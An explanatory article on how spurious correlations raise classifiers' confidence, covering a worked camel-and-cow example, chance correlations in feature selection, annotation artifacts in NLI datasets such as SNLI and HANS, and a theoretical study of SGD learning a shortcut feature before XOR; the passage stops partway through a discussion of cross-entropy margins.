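# How to keep learned classifiers from gaining confidence from spurious correlations

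## How an unrelated cue can raise a classifier's confidence

A classifier is a trained model that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, to one of several classes, usually with a probability for each. It learns from examples that people have labelled, and it can use any feature, or property of the input, that helps predict the label. Photographs mostly show camels in deserts and cows in pastures, so the colour of the ground predicts the animal quite well, and a classifier trained on these photographs may come to depend on it. The shape of the animal is a core feature, which is one the classifier is meant to use. The sand is a spurious feature, which is one that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is about and may stop predicting the label elsewhere. The link between the sand and the label "camel" is a spurious correlation.

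Such a link affects the classifier's confidence, which is the probability it gives to the class it predicts. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) gives an early example from a commercial image-tagging service. The service labeled a cow on an alpine pasture "cow" with a probability of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its five most probable labels included water, beach and seashore, but not cow. These are single pictures chosen to make a point. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) built on them a thought experiment about cows and camels that researchers have used ever since.

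### Why training puts the cue to use

Developers usually train a classifier by empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which means choosing the model with the lowest average loss over the training examples. The usual loss is cross-entropy. For one example it equals −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct class. The loss is 0.01 when p is 0.99, 0.11 when p is 0.9, and 1.14 when p is 0.32.

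Cross-entropy is "strictly proper", which means that its average over the data is lowest only when the model's probabilities equal the true ones (*Generative Cross-Entropy*, 2026). With unlimited data and no limit on the model, ERM therefore arrives at the true probability of each class given everything in the picture, including the ground. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) adds that the ERM objective doesn't refer to spurious features, so it doesn't discourage the model from using them. Networks also tend to pick up simple features, such as a patch of beige, before complex ones, such as a camel, a tendency known as simplicity bias.

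A classifier is calibrated when its probabilities match the observed frequencies. For example, about 40% of the inputs that it gives a probability of 0.4 should turn out to be positive. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) show in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* that a low loss does not guarantee calibration when the model can express only certain functions. Even logistic regression can be badly miscalibrated. But they also note that recent large networks are often well calibrated without any correction. The extra confidence that a classifier draws from sand therefore need not be a flaw in the training, since it may be exactly right for pictures from the same source as the training data.

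### The camel example in numbers

In this invented example, a collection has equal numbers of camel and cow pictures. Some animals are far away or half hidden, so the outline looks like a camel's in 90% of the camel pictures and 10% of the cow pictures. Sand appears behind 95% of the camels and 5% of the cows, and grass appears behind the rest.

The arithmetic is easiest in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of one class's probability to the other's. A camel-like outline alone gives a 90% probability of a camel, so the log-odds are ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20. Sand alone gives 95%, or ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94. If the two cues are independent given the class, meaning that the outline carries no information about the ground among camels or among cows, Bayes' rule lets us add these increments, which the statistician I. J. Good called weights of evidence. The sum is 5.14, or a probability of 99.4%.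 Grass behind the same outline subtracts 2.94 instead, and the probability falls to 32%.

| Outline | Ground | Log-odds for camel | Probability of camel | Share of the collection | Actual share of camels where ground and species are unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| camel-like | sand | 5.1 | 99.4% | 43% | 90% |
| camel-like | grass | −0.7 | 32% | 7% | 90% |
| cow-like | sand | 0.7 | 68% | 7% | 10% |
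| cow-like | grass | −5.1 | 0.6% | 43% | 10% |

On 86% of the pictures the two cues agree, and the classifier is almost certain. On the other 14% they disagree, and the classifier follows the ground because sand has the larger weight. Its answer therefore matches the ground in every picture, and the outline changes only its confidence.

Using both cues improves the classifier by the measures that ERM uses. Accuracy rises from 90% with the outline alone to 95% with both cues, and average loss falls from 0.33 to 0.12. The harm is visible only after splitting the pictures into groups of examples that share a label and a value of the spurious feature, such as camels on grass. The classifier mistakes every camel on grass for a cow, because even the clearest outline raises its probability for "camel" to only 32%. Its worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where it does worst, is therefore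 zero. Camels on grass make up only 2.5% of the collection, so they have little effect on the average.

The last column of the table describes a different environment. An environment is a source of data with its own conditions, such as one country or one hospital. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) treats each environment as a separate joint distribution of inputs and labels. Arjovsky and colleagues imagine one country where 80% of the cows stand on green pasture and another where 90% do. Suppose that in a third environment, such as a zoo, half the cows and half the camels stand on sand. The classifier still gives a camel-like outline on sand a 99.4% probability of being a camel, when the correct probability is 90%, so it is wrong about such pictures about seventeen times as often as its confidence implies. Its overall accuracy drops to 50%, and its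 average loss rises to 0.79, which is worse than the 0.69 it would get by answering "50%" to every picture. The outline-only classifier is still 90% accurate.

Trained networks show the same effect. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, searched the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and found 322 spurious features in 233 of them. A bird feeder is visible in about 15% of the training images for "hummingbird", and part of one in another 15%. Four ImageNet classifiers labelled photographs of feeders as hummingbirds when no hummingbird was present, even some with bees on the feeder. The researchers had used the feature they were testing to help pick these photographs, so the result shows that a feeder alone can be enough, but not how often this happens. *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution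 Detection* (2021) reports error rates for methods that should flag images belonging to none of the known classes, each set to accept 95% of the familiar images. On average, they wrongly accepted 37% of the unfamiliar images that were unrelated to the spurious feature and 74% of those that contained it.

### Where the correlations come from

Some spurious correlations arise by chance because the sample is finite. In a set of ten pictures, five each of two animals, a property that is present or absent at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching the label in every picture. A photograph has far more than a thousand properties, so a few will match perfectly by chance, and a flexible enough model can learn them.

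Other spurious correlations have a common cause. In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2026) give the example of the tide and the brightness of the night, which rise and fall together because the phase of the moon drives both. Brightening the night with lamps would not move the tide. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) describes the same pattern in animals and their surroundings. A water bird's characteristics determine both its class and where it lives, so the water in the picture predicts the class without causing it.

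The way people select or label data can also create a spurious correlation. *Navigating Shortcuts* gives the hypothetical example of a collection in which only the pictures of water birds have a photographer's signature, so the signature predicts the label only because of how the pictures were collected. Similarly, if annotators guess the species of a distant animal from the ground it stands on, the ground will predict the label even where it doesn't predict the animal. A correlation can also have more than one origin. Arjovsky and colleagues attribute the correlation in the cow and camel example to biased selection, but it also reflects the fact that camels live in deserts.

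Developers usually set aside a random part of their data and measure accuracy on it. A coincidence in the training data is unlikely to recur there, so a model that has learned coincidences does badly. But a correlation produced by a common cause, or by a habit of the photographers or annotators, appears in both parts, so the test doesn't reveal that a model relies on it. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a three-layer network to tell stars from moons in images where stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement but fell to random guessing when the positions changed, because it had learned the location and ignored the shape. More data of the same kind would not have helped, since every additional image would have repeated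 the pattern. Arjovsky and colleagues add that shuffling data from several sources before splitting it discards information about how correlations differ between sources, which could be used to separate stable correlations from unstable ones.

In early twentieth-century Germany, a horse called Clever Hans appeared to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. He passed many tests under similar conditions, before audiences and with a questioner who knew the answer. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was responding to small involuntary changes in the questioner's posture and face. Pfungst kept the task the same but varied whether Hans could see the questioner. Hans answered 50 of 56 questions correctly when he could see the questioner and 2 of 35 when he could not. Machine-learning researchers now call a model's reliance on unintended cues "Clever Hans behaviour".

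Beery and colleagues did something similar with camera traps, the motion-triggered cameras that biologists use to monitor wildlife. They trained a classifier on pictures from ten locations in the American Southwest. It misclassified 19% of the pictures that the same cameras took on other days and 41% of the pictures from nine new locations. The mix of species was similar, so it probably does not explain the gap. Cropping the pictures to the animal reduced the error rates to 8% and 20%, but the rate at the new locations was still more than twice as high, so the background cannot explain the whole gap either.

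A drop in accuracy on other data is a sign of trouble, but it does not identify the cue. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) tested CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with text, on a benchmark that divides animal pictures into an easy and a hard set to measure reliance on backgrounds. CLIP misclassified 32% of the easy pictures and 47% of the hard ones. But when the researchers examined which image regions had driven each answer, errors due to the background came to 6% and 7%. Most mistakes were between similar species, such as a jaguar taken for a cheetah. In a separate test, they used an image-editing model to place objects from 33 classes in front of 20 kinds of background, and CLIP's accuracy fell by 24 percentage points on average. The background mattered very unevenly, with some classes hardly changing and others losing more than 50 points. Part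 of the drop may also come from the editing.

### Four meanings of "spurious"

In statistics a correlation is spurious if it is not causal. Few machine-learning researchers use the word in that way. Bell and Wang examined 287 papers on the subject and found a causal definition in only 12. The rest judged correlations by what they do in practice, and the authors sort these judgements into four senses, which a single paper may combine:

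- **Generalisability** (126 papers): the correlation fails to hold in new data.
- **Relevance** (104 papers): the feature is not part of the task.
- **Harmfulness** (80 papers): using the correlation harms people, for instance through worse results for a minority.
- **Human-likeness** (53 papers): a person doing the same task would not use it.

The sand behind a camel is spurious in the sense of relevance wherever the classifier is used. Whether it is spurious in the sense of generalisability depends on where people take the next pictures. The answer is mixed in the sense of human-likeness, because people also recognise objects faster in their expected surroundings, though Geirhos and colleagues point out that missing surroundings disturb people much less than classifiers. These senses of "spurious" can also contradict each other. Mentions of minority groups correlate with abuse in online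 comments, and Bell and Wang regard that correlation as real and stable, so it generalises. But a filter that uses it will flag harmless comments in which people mention that they are gay.

Which correlations a developer should remove depends on what "spurious" means. Someone who removes every non-causal correlation will lose some that are stable and useful. For example, the brightness of the night sky is a fair predictor of the tide, and will remain one because both depend on the moon. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) proves that, depending on the causal structure of the data, a predictor that does not change when a spurious factor changes may have to leave out information that is useful in every environment. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) argues that even an unstable feature can add information that the core features lack, provided that the classifier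 can adjust its use of the feature to each environment. Without that adjustment, the developer has to choose between accuracy in the original environment and accuracy elsewhere. In the camel example, ignoring the ground lowers accuracy by five percentage points on pictures from the original source and raises it by forty in the zoo.

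## Word cues and chance correlations in text data

In natural language inference (NLI), a classifier receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts how they are related. Given the premise "Two dogs are running through a field", the hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" must be true (entailment), "The pets are sitting on a couch" must be false (contradiction), and "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" could be either (neutral). The label depends on both sentences together, so a single word should reveal little about it. But a dataset may contain tens of thousands of different words, and each is a possible cue. Some correlate with a label by chance, and others because of how people wrote the sentences.

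### How large a chance correlation can get

Suppose a developer has n texts and p features that have nothing to do with the label. In a sample, each feature will still correlate slightly with the label, typically by about 1/√n, or 0.1 for 100 texts. The largest of the p correlations is much bigger. The probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t falls roughly like e^(−t²/2), so about one in p such variables exceeds t = √(2 ln p). The largest sample correlation is therefore roughly

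√(2 ln p / n).

For 10,000 features and 100 texts, this gives 0.43, slightly above the usual maximum of about 0.38. A hundred times as many features would raise the figure only to 0.53, but a hundred times as many texts would lower it to 0.04.

Fan, Han and Liu (2013), in *Challenges of Big Data Analysis*, simulated chance correlations with 60 observations of either 800 or 6,400 independent variables. The largest correlation between the first variable and any other rose with the number of variables. Combinations of variables correlated with the first even more strongly, and with 6,400 variables, the best combination of four was practically indistinguishable from it. If the first variable were the activity of a gene that causes a disease, four irrelevant genes would predict the disease about equally well.

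Chance correlations can make a classifier overconfident. In an invented example, a developer has 100 texts, 50 in each of two classes, and attaches 10,000 random numbers to each text as features. The developer keeps the ten features that correlate best with the label, at about 0.32 to 0.38 each, and fits a classifier that adds up their contributions to the log-odds. It classifies about 88% of the 100 texts correctly. On new texts it is right half the time, but its average confidence is still about 80%, because the ten features vary as much as before and the classifier still treats that variation as evidence.

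To cross-validate the classifier, the developer divides the 100 texts into ten parts, trains on nine, tests on the tenth, and repeats this until each part has served as the test. This catches the problem only if the developer also repeats the feature selection in every round, using only the 90 training texts. The estimated accuracy is then about 50%, which is correct. If the developer instead chooses the ten features beforehand, using all 100 texts, the estimate is about 85%, because the features were selected partly for their correlation with the labels in the test texts.

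The statistician David Freedman described the same problem for regression in 1983. In *Freedman's paradox*, the blogger Alexej (2017) reran Freedman's simulation 1,000 times, using 100 rows of random numbers with 50 predictors and an outcome unrelated to any of them. The regression on all 50 predictors had an average overall p-value of 0.50, as expected from noise. A second regression on the same rows, using only the predictors with individual p-values below 0.25, had an average overall p-value of 0.011. Freedman warned that models built this way "appear to have a lot of explanatory power".

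The error also affects stated uncertainty. In *Model selection bias and Freedman's paradox*, Lukacs, Burnham and Anderson (2009) applied stepwise selection, a common procedure that adds and removes variables according to their p-values, to 40 observations of 20 unrelated variables. With a p-value threshold of 0.15, the 95% confidence intervals for the selected variables contained the true value of zero only 41.9% of the time. With a threshold of 0.05, the intervals would never contain zero, because a variable would enter only if its interval excluded zero. A stricter threshold therefore admits fewer false variables but makes each one look more certain.

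Selection also exaggerates real effects. When the true slope of a variable was 0.05, stepwise selection estimated it at 0.168 on average, because it picked the variable mainly in samples that overstated the effect. Averaging over all possible models, with more weight on those that fit better, lowered the estimate to 0.031 and restored coverage for unrelated variables to about 95%.

### A test for single words

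*Are Discoveries Spurious?* (2015) works out the distribution of the largest chance correlation and proposes its upper limit as the baseline that a discovery should beat. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, apply similar reasoning to words. Their test compares p̂, the share of a label among the n occurrences of a word, with p₀, the share one would expect if the word carried no information:

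z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

With three equally common labels, p₀ is 1/3. If a word occurs in 1,000 pairs and 45% of them are contradictions, the denominator is 0.0149 and z is 7.8. Among 10,000 uninformative words, the largest z would be about √(2 ln 10,000), or 4.3, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The word raises the log-odds of a contradiction by about 0.5. That is much less than the 2.94 that sand contributed to "camel", but small contributions from the many words in a sentence can add up.

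The researchers tested 28,000 words from SNLI, a large NLI dataset. With an ordinary 1% threshold, about 280 uninformative words would have passed for each label. They therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests and here requires a z of about 5. The necessary imbalance depends on how often a word occurs:

| Occurrences of the word | Share of one label needed to pass |
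|---|---|
| 100 | 57% |
| 1,000 | 41% |
| 10,000 | 36% |
| 100,000 | 34% |

Earlier searches ranked words only by how strongly they were associated with a label, which favours rare words with extreme imbalances. The new test also found common words with slight imbalances, such as "for" and "to" in neutral pairs and "there" and "near" in entailments.

These slight imbalances affect trained models. Gardner and colleagues gave single words to a language model trained on SNLI. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z and the 50 with the lowest. The model gave the label a higher probability for the high-z words, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. In a model trained on RTE, a dataset about a hundredth of the size, the difference for entailment was 2.2 points. Real inputs are never single words, so these figures measure the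 model's starting bias and may overstate or understate the words' effect in a sentence.

### Which word correlations to remove

Gardner and colleagues regard every correlation between a single word and a label as spurious in a language-understanding task. They argue that even "amazing" should not reveal whether a film review is positive, because the word can be negated or used sarcastically. They call tasks in which no single feature is informative "competency problems".

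Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replied that such correlations arise in almost any text, even without biased writers. He considered short reviews with a subject, a linking phrase and an adjective, such as "the pizza was delicious". Suppose that half the reviews are positive and that one in ten reviews of each kind contains a negation. Then 90% of the reviews containing "delicious" are positive. The adjective and the negation would both be uninformative only if exactly half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones contained a negation, which isn't how people write.

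The word "pizza" may also predict a positive review, if the reviewers like pizza. But replacing "pizza" with "sushi" leaves the sentiment unchanged, while replacing "delicious" with "greasy" reverses it. Eisenstein would focus on words like "pizza", which predict the label in the data but do not affect it. Counting words and labels cannot identify them, so the developer has to know something about the task. Counting can also miss words that matter. In a perfectly balanced dataset, neither "delicious" nor "wasn't" predicts the label by itself, although changing either one reverses it.

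Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, separate two properties of a feature. Its probability of necessity is the probability that the label would change if something else replaced the feature. Its probability of sufficiency is the probability that adding the feature to an example with a different label would produce the label. A director's name in a film review is low on both, so a classifier should ignore it. The word "not" in "The differential will not grow" is often necessary for a contradiction but rarely sufficient, because the label also depends on the premise. A classifier still has to use "not", and Joshi and colleagues found that erasing a necessary feature from a model's internal representation significantly reduced the model's performance. The aim with such words is to remove the excess weight that the training data give them. For negation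 in NLI, much of that excess comes from the people who wrote the sentences.

### Annotators' habits and the HANS test

To build SNLI and its successor MultiNLI, researchers showed crowd workers a premise and asked them to write one hypothesis for each label. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. The task should be nearly impossible without the premise, but the classifier was right on 67.0% of the SNLI test pairs, compared with 34.3% for always giving the most common label. On MultiNLI's two test sets it was right on 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for the same baseline.

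The workers had found quick ways to write hypotheses. For contradictions, they often negated the premise with "nobody", "no" or "never", or wrote that someone was sleeping. The word "cat" also indicated a contradiction, probably because many of the premises described dogs. For neutral hypotheses, they added a purpose or a detail, and for entailments, they used general words such as "animal" and "outdoors". The instructions given to SNLI workers may have encouraged some of this, since they included the example about the two dogs.

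Gururangan and colleagues then divided the test pairs into an easy set, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and a hard set, which it got wrong. The best of three full NLI models scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones. Part of that gap comes from the way the pairs were selected, since the hard set contains pairs in which the wording of the hypothesis points to the wrong label as well as pairs in which it is no help.

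Some cues involve both sentences. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models predict entailment whenever the premise contains all the words of the hypothesis. In MultiNLI they counted 2,158 such pairs that were entailments and 261 that were not, so the rule is right for 89% of them. It fails when the premise is "The doctor was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis is "The doctor paid the actor". They also considered two narrower versions of the rule. One accepts any unbroken string of words from the premise, so it wrongly predicts that "The doctor near the actor danced" entails "The actor danced". The other accepts any complete clause, so it wrongly predicts that "If the artist slept, the actor ran" entails "The artist slept".

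The HANS test set contains 30,000 generated pairs, 10,000 for each version of the rule. Each version predicts entailment for all of its pairs, which is correct for half of them. Four models trained on MultiNLI were nearly perfect on the entailments, but most of their scores on the other half were below 10%, when guessing would give 50%. Crowd workers also found HANS harder than MultiNLI, with an average accuracy of 76%, but they did about equally well on the two halves. Three linguists averaged 97%.

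Joshi and colleagues later reported scores for two pretrained language models, which had learned from a large body of general text before the NLI training. BERT-base scored 99.2% on the entailments in HANS and 12.9% on the non-entailments. RoBERTa-large, a bigger model with more pretraining, scored 99.9% and 56.2%. But on MultiNLI pairs whose sentences shared most of their words, the two models recognised 82.5% and 93.6% of the non-entailments. HANS uses constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, so a low score on HANS may reflect unfamiliar grammar as well as reliance on shared words.

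### From a pattern in the data to a cue the model uses

A model may not rely on a correlation that exists in its training data. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) describes an automated procedure that separates the question of whether a correlation exists from the question of whether a model relies on it. First, a language model reads unlabelled examples and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false for any pair of sentences. Programs can express patterns that a list of single words cannot, such as "the hypothesis is more than 1.5 times as long as the premise". For MultiNLI, the language model proposed 625 patterns, and 172 remained after faulty programs and near-duplicates were removed.

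The second step tests each of the 172 patterns against each of the three labels. About 26 of these 516 tests would pass a 5% threshold by chance. Ravuru and Srivastava use the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false discoveries among the patterns that pass. Bonferroni is stricter because it limits the probability of even one false discovery. A pattern must then pass again on held-out examples. Finally, the researchers remove overlapping patterns and keep the ten with the highest scores.

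The third step checks the model's errors for signs of reliance. If a model relies on negation, it should predict "contradiction" unusually often for pairs that contain a negation but are not contradictions. All ten patterns passed this check. However, something else that often accompanies negation could cause the same errors, so in the fourth step a language model rewrites the pair to remove the pattern but keep the label, as one might change "The shop is not open" to "The shop is closed". A program confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks that the relation between the sentences is the same. The researchers conclude that the classifier uses the pattern if its probability for the associated label falls by more than a set minimum and the fall is statistically significant.

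They applied the procedure to the smaller "base" versions of BERT and RoBERTa and trained each model three times. BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa used six. Five of the patterns appear below. The odds ratio is the odds of the label when the pattern is present divided by the odds of the label when the pattern is absent.

| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Change in the label's probability after removal (points) | BERT uses it | RoBERTa uses it |
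|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | entailment | 3.5 | −15.0 | yes | yes |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | neutral | 3.3 | −11.1 | yes | yes |
| Negation in the hypothesis | contradiction | 2.9 | −7.9 | yes | yes |
| "There", "is", "was" or "are" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | contradiction | 5.4 | −6.8 | yes | no |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | contradiction | 10.0 | −7.4 | no | no |

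The last row is weak evidence for Ravuru and Srivastava's claim that a strong correlation in the data need not affect the model. The average change of −7.4 points is close to that for ordinary negation, so the pattern presumably failed because the change was not statistically significant. The pattern occurs in only 1% of contradictions, which leaves few pairs to test. The difference between BERT and RoBERTa is better supported, since for three patterns RoBERTa's probabilities barely changed in any of the three training runs.

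When several patterns occur in the same pair, the language model's edits usually remove them together, so the measured change is an upper bound on the effect of any one of them. In a manual check of 100 edits, 94 kept the correct label.

As a control, the researchers ran the procedure on two collections of film reviews. It found words such as "excellent" and "worst", with odds ratios of about 5, but none of the 13 patterns they could test had a significant effect on BERT's predictions. They interpret this as a correct negative result, because sentiment words are central to the task. But an edit that removes "excellent" and keeps the review positive will usually replace it with another positive word. The result shows that BERT does not depend on particular sentiment words, but not how much it depends on sentiment words in general.

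The largest effects appeared in CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity. Removing mentions of religion, race or sexual orientation, together with any other listed patterns in the comment, lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 43 to 52 percentage points. The ten single words most associated with toxicity were all insults and covered none of the identity groups, while the patterns covered six of the eight that the dataset's creators had marked. The researchers used the patterns to define groups and retrained BERT's final layer, which raised worst-group accuracy from 59% to 72%. An earlier study that used hand-labelled groups had reached 70%.

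### Word cues and calibration

Word cues can make a classifier highly confident. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) describes a model given only the hypothesis. Its average confidence was 0.84 for contradictions, where its strongest cues were "not", "nobody", "no" and "never". For neutral pairs and entailments, which have less distinctive wording, it was 0.62 and 0.58 respectively. Such confidence can be well calibrated on sentences from the same annotators but too high on sentences by other writers.

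Bihani and Rayz (2025), in *The Reliability Paradox*, compared calibration with the use of shortcuts in five pretrained language models on eight tasks. They measured calibration with expected calibration error, which sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins. They counted a prediction as shortcut-based if the words that contributed most to it were among the 5% most strongly associated with the predicted label. When the models sorted news stories by topic, 92% to 97% of their predictions were shortcut-based, yet the calibration error was only 0.01.

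Bihani and Rayz's news results show that a model can have a low calibration error and still rely heavily on individual words. They also conclude that better-calibrated models tend to rely more on shortcuts, but their results vary too much between tasks to establish a rule. In detecting hate speech, the models made similar use of shortcuts, 92% to 95%, with calibration errors of 0.36 to 0.48. The measure of shortcut use also counts words such as "President" in stories about world politics, which Bihani and Rayz accept can be genuine cues.

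### What more data and stricter tests can fix

More data shrinks chance correlations. With the 392,702 training pairs of MultiNLI, the largest correlation among 10,000 unrelated features would be about 0.007. Rare words are an exception, because a word that occurs in only ten pairs can match a label by chance however large the dataset is. A correction for multiple testing keeps most such words off a list of suspected cues, and a second test on separate data removes more, but a classifier can still learn them.

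None of this removes correlations caused by annotators' habits. In Gardner and colleagues' model of such a habit, a writer thinks of an example at random. If a certain word appears with the "wrong" one of two labels, the writer discards the example with probability r and thinks of another. The word then appears with the favoured label in a share 1/(2 − r) of cases, which is 52.6% for r = 0.1, compared with 50% without the habit. This share does not depend on the size of the dataset, so more data makes the habit easier to detect but does not weaken it. For r = 0.1, z is about 0.5 after 100 occurrences and about 5.3 after 10,000. A second test on held-out pairs will confirm the correlation, because the same people wrote them.

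Hiring more annotators tends to cancel out personal quirks, but not habits the annotators share, for instance because they all read the same instructions. Replacing the annotators with language models does not solve the problem either. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that hypothesis-only classifiers also do well on NLI data written by language models. Classifiers trained on one model's sentences did better on other models' sentences than on SNLI, which suggests that the models' writing has patterns in common.

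Deleting examples can create a new cue. Gururangan and colleagues point out that if a developer removes every contradiction containing "no", the word will indicate that a pair is not a contradiction. Editing examples works better if the edits change the label about half the time. Gardner and colleagues derive this condition under strong assumptions and examine two hand-edited datasets. In a set of yes-or-no questions, edits in which a typical word appeared changed the answer 43% of the time, and most of the word correlations disappeared. In a set of film reviews, every edit reversed the label, and about as many correlations remained as before.

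Another option is to add examples that contradict the cue. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs like those in HANS to MultiNLI, an increase of about 8%, and retrained their four models. Almost all the errors on HANS disappeared, except in a model that had no access to word order. They then repeated the experiment but left some kinds of sentence out of the added pairs. BERT did well on some of the missing kinds, but it got every passive sentence wrong when the correct answer was entailment. The added pairs still included many passive sentences that were not entailments, so BERT had probably learned the passive as a new cue for non-entailment.

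## A small network that learns the easier cue first

In the camel example, the outline was unclear in some pictures, so the ground supplied information that the outline lacked. But networks also rely on spurious features when the core feature determines the label completely. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an experiment that Shah and colleagues published in 2020. Each image joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph. One class always paired a 0 with a car and the other a 1 with a truck, so either half identified the class. All the networks relied entirely on the digit, and replacing the photograph did not change their answers. Using larger networks, adding regularisation or combining several networks did not change this result.

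Researchers attribute such results to simplicity bias, since the digit is simpler than the photograph. But it is hard to say what makes one feature of a real image simpler than another. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) therefore studied an artificial task with exactly defined features, for which they could prove how training proceeds.

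### The task and the network

Each input is a list of d numbers, all +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are equal, a function called "exclusive or" (XOR). Neither number predicts the label by itself, so a classifier has to combine them. The third number is the spurious feature, which equals the label in all but a fraction λ of the examples. The other d − 3 numbers are random.

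| First number | Second number | Label | Third number in most examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

If λ is 0.1, a classifier that copies the third number is right 90% of the time, and one that computes XOR is always right. Examples where the third number matches the label form the majority group, and the rest form the minority group.

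The network has two layers. Each neuron in the first layer computes a weighted sum of the inputs and replaces negative sums with zero (ReLU). The second layer multiplies each neuron's result by an output weight and averages the products to get the network's log-odds for the label +1. Two neurons are enough to copy the third number, while XOR requires four.

Training starts from small random weights. At each step the network processes a batch of examples, and the training algorithm, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Every batch consists of new examples, so the network cannot succeed by memorising old ones.

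### Three phases of training

At first the network gives every input a probability close to 50%. The third number usually matches the label, so most examples push its weight in the same direction. The pushes on the first two numbers' weights mostly cancel out. They add up only in the examples where these two numbers decide whether a neuron's sum is above zero, about one example in ten when d is 100. For λ = 0.1, LaBonte and Muthukumar's formulas then imply that the initial push towards the spurious feature is about ten times the push towards XOR.

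The first phase is very short. A neuron helps to copy the third number only if its weight on that number has the same sign as its output weight. About half the neurons start with mismatched signs, and training soon aligns them.

In the second phase, the spurious feature grows exponentially, because a larger output weight speeds up the growth of the input weight and vice versa. The XOR feature also grows, but starts far behind. By the end of this phase, the network copies the third number for almost every input.

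The third phase takes up most of the training. It depends on the margin, the log-odds that the network gives to the correct label. Each example pushes on the weights in proportion to the probability that the network gives to the wrong label. Once the network gives the correct label a 99% probability on majority examples, each of them pushes with a strength of only 0.01, compared with 0.5 at the start. This also weakens their push towards XOR, which gives the right answer for them too. The minority examples now push with a strength of 0.99, but there are few of them. If λ is 0.001, the average push towards XOR is about 0.011, a forty-fifth of its initial strength.

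LaBonte and Muthukumar simulated a network of ten neurons with d = 100, λ = 0.1 and batches of 5,000 examples. The phases appeared as the theory describes. The spurious weights aligned, rose steeply and then levelled off, while the XOR weights stayed small.

### The theorem and its condition

The main theorem shows that, with high probability, the network's accuracy tends to 1 on the majority and to 0 on the minority as d grows. This happens even though the network has seen about as many examples as it would need to learn XOR if the third number were random. The theorem requires λ to shrink faster than 1/ln d, so the exceptions must become rarer as the inputs get longer. It also covers only a limited period of training, so the network might learn XOR later.

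The outcome can be different if λ stays constant. If the network relies only on the spurious feature, that feature stops growing when the network's confidence reaches 1 − λ, or 90% for λ = 0.1. This is the calibrated confidence for a classifier that uses only the third number. The majority examples then still push with a strength of 0.1 and the minority examples with 0.9, so the average push towards XOR is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, and XOR can still grow. In simulations with a large enough λ, several neurons learned XOR after about 500 steps, and the network eventually classified both groups perfectly.

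The paper describes this evidence as preliminary, but it also derives a formula for how long XOR takes to catch up in a simplified one-neuron model. If the XOR feature starts at 0.001, reducing λ from 0.1 to 0.01 makes catching up take about 4.6 times as long.

After the network learns XOR, some neurons still represent the third number, which is the spurious feature, while others represent XOR. In the simplified model, the two features' contributions to the margin add up for majority examples and partly cancel for minority examples. A network can therefore classify every example correctly and still be more confident when the spurious feature agrees with the label. The results also bear on two correction methods. Just Train Twice assumes that networks learn spurious features first, and Deep Feature Reweighting assumes that they learn both spurious and core features. The second assumption holds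 in these simulations but not under the conditions of the theorem.

### Why cross-entropy keeps rewarding a cue that already works

The cross-entropy loss on an example with margin m is ln(1 + e^(−m)), which shrinks as m grows but never reaches zero. It is 0.127 for m = 2, 0.0067 for m = 5 and 0.00005 for m = 10. A classifier that already gets every training example right can therefore still lower its loss by enlarging its margins. For linear classifiers, long training leads towards the "max-margin" solution, the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1.

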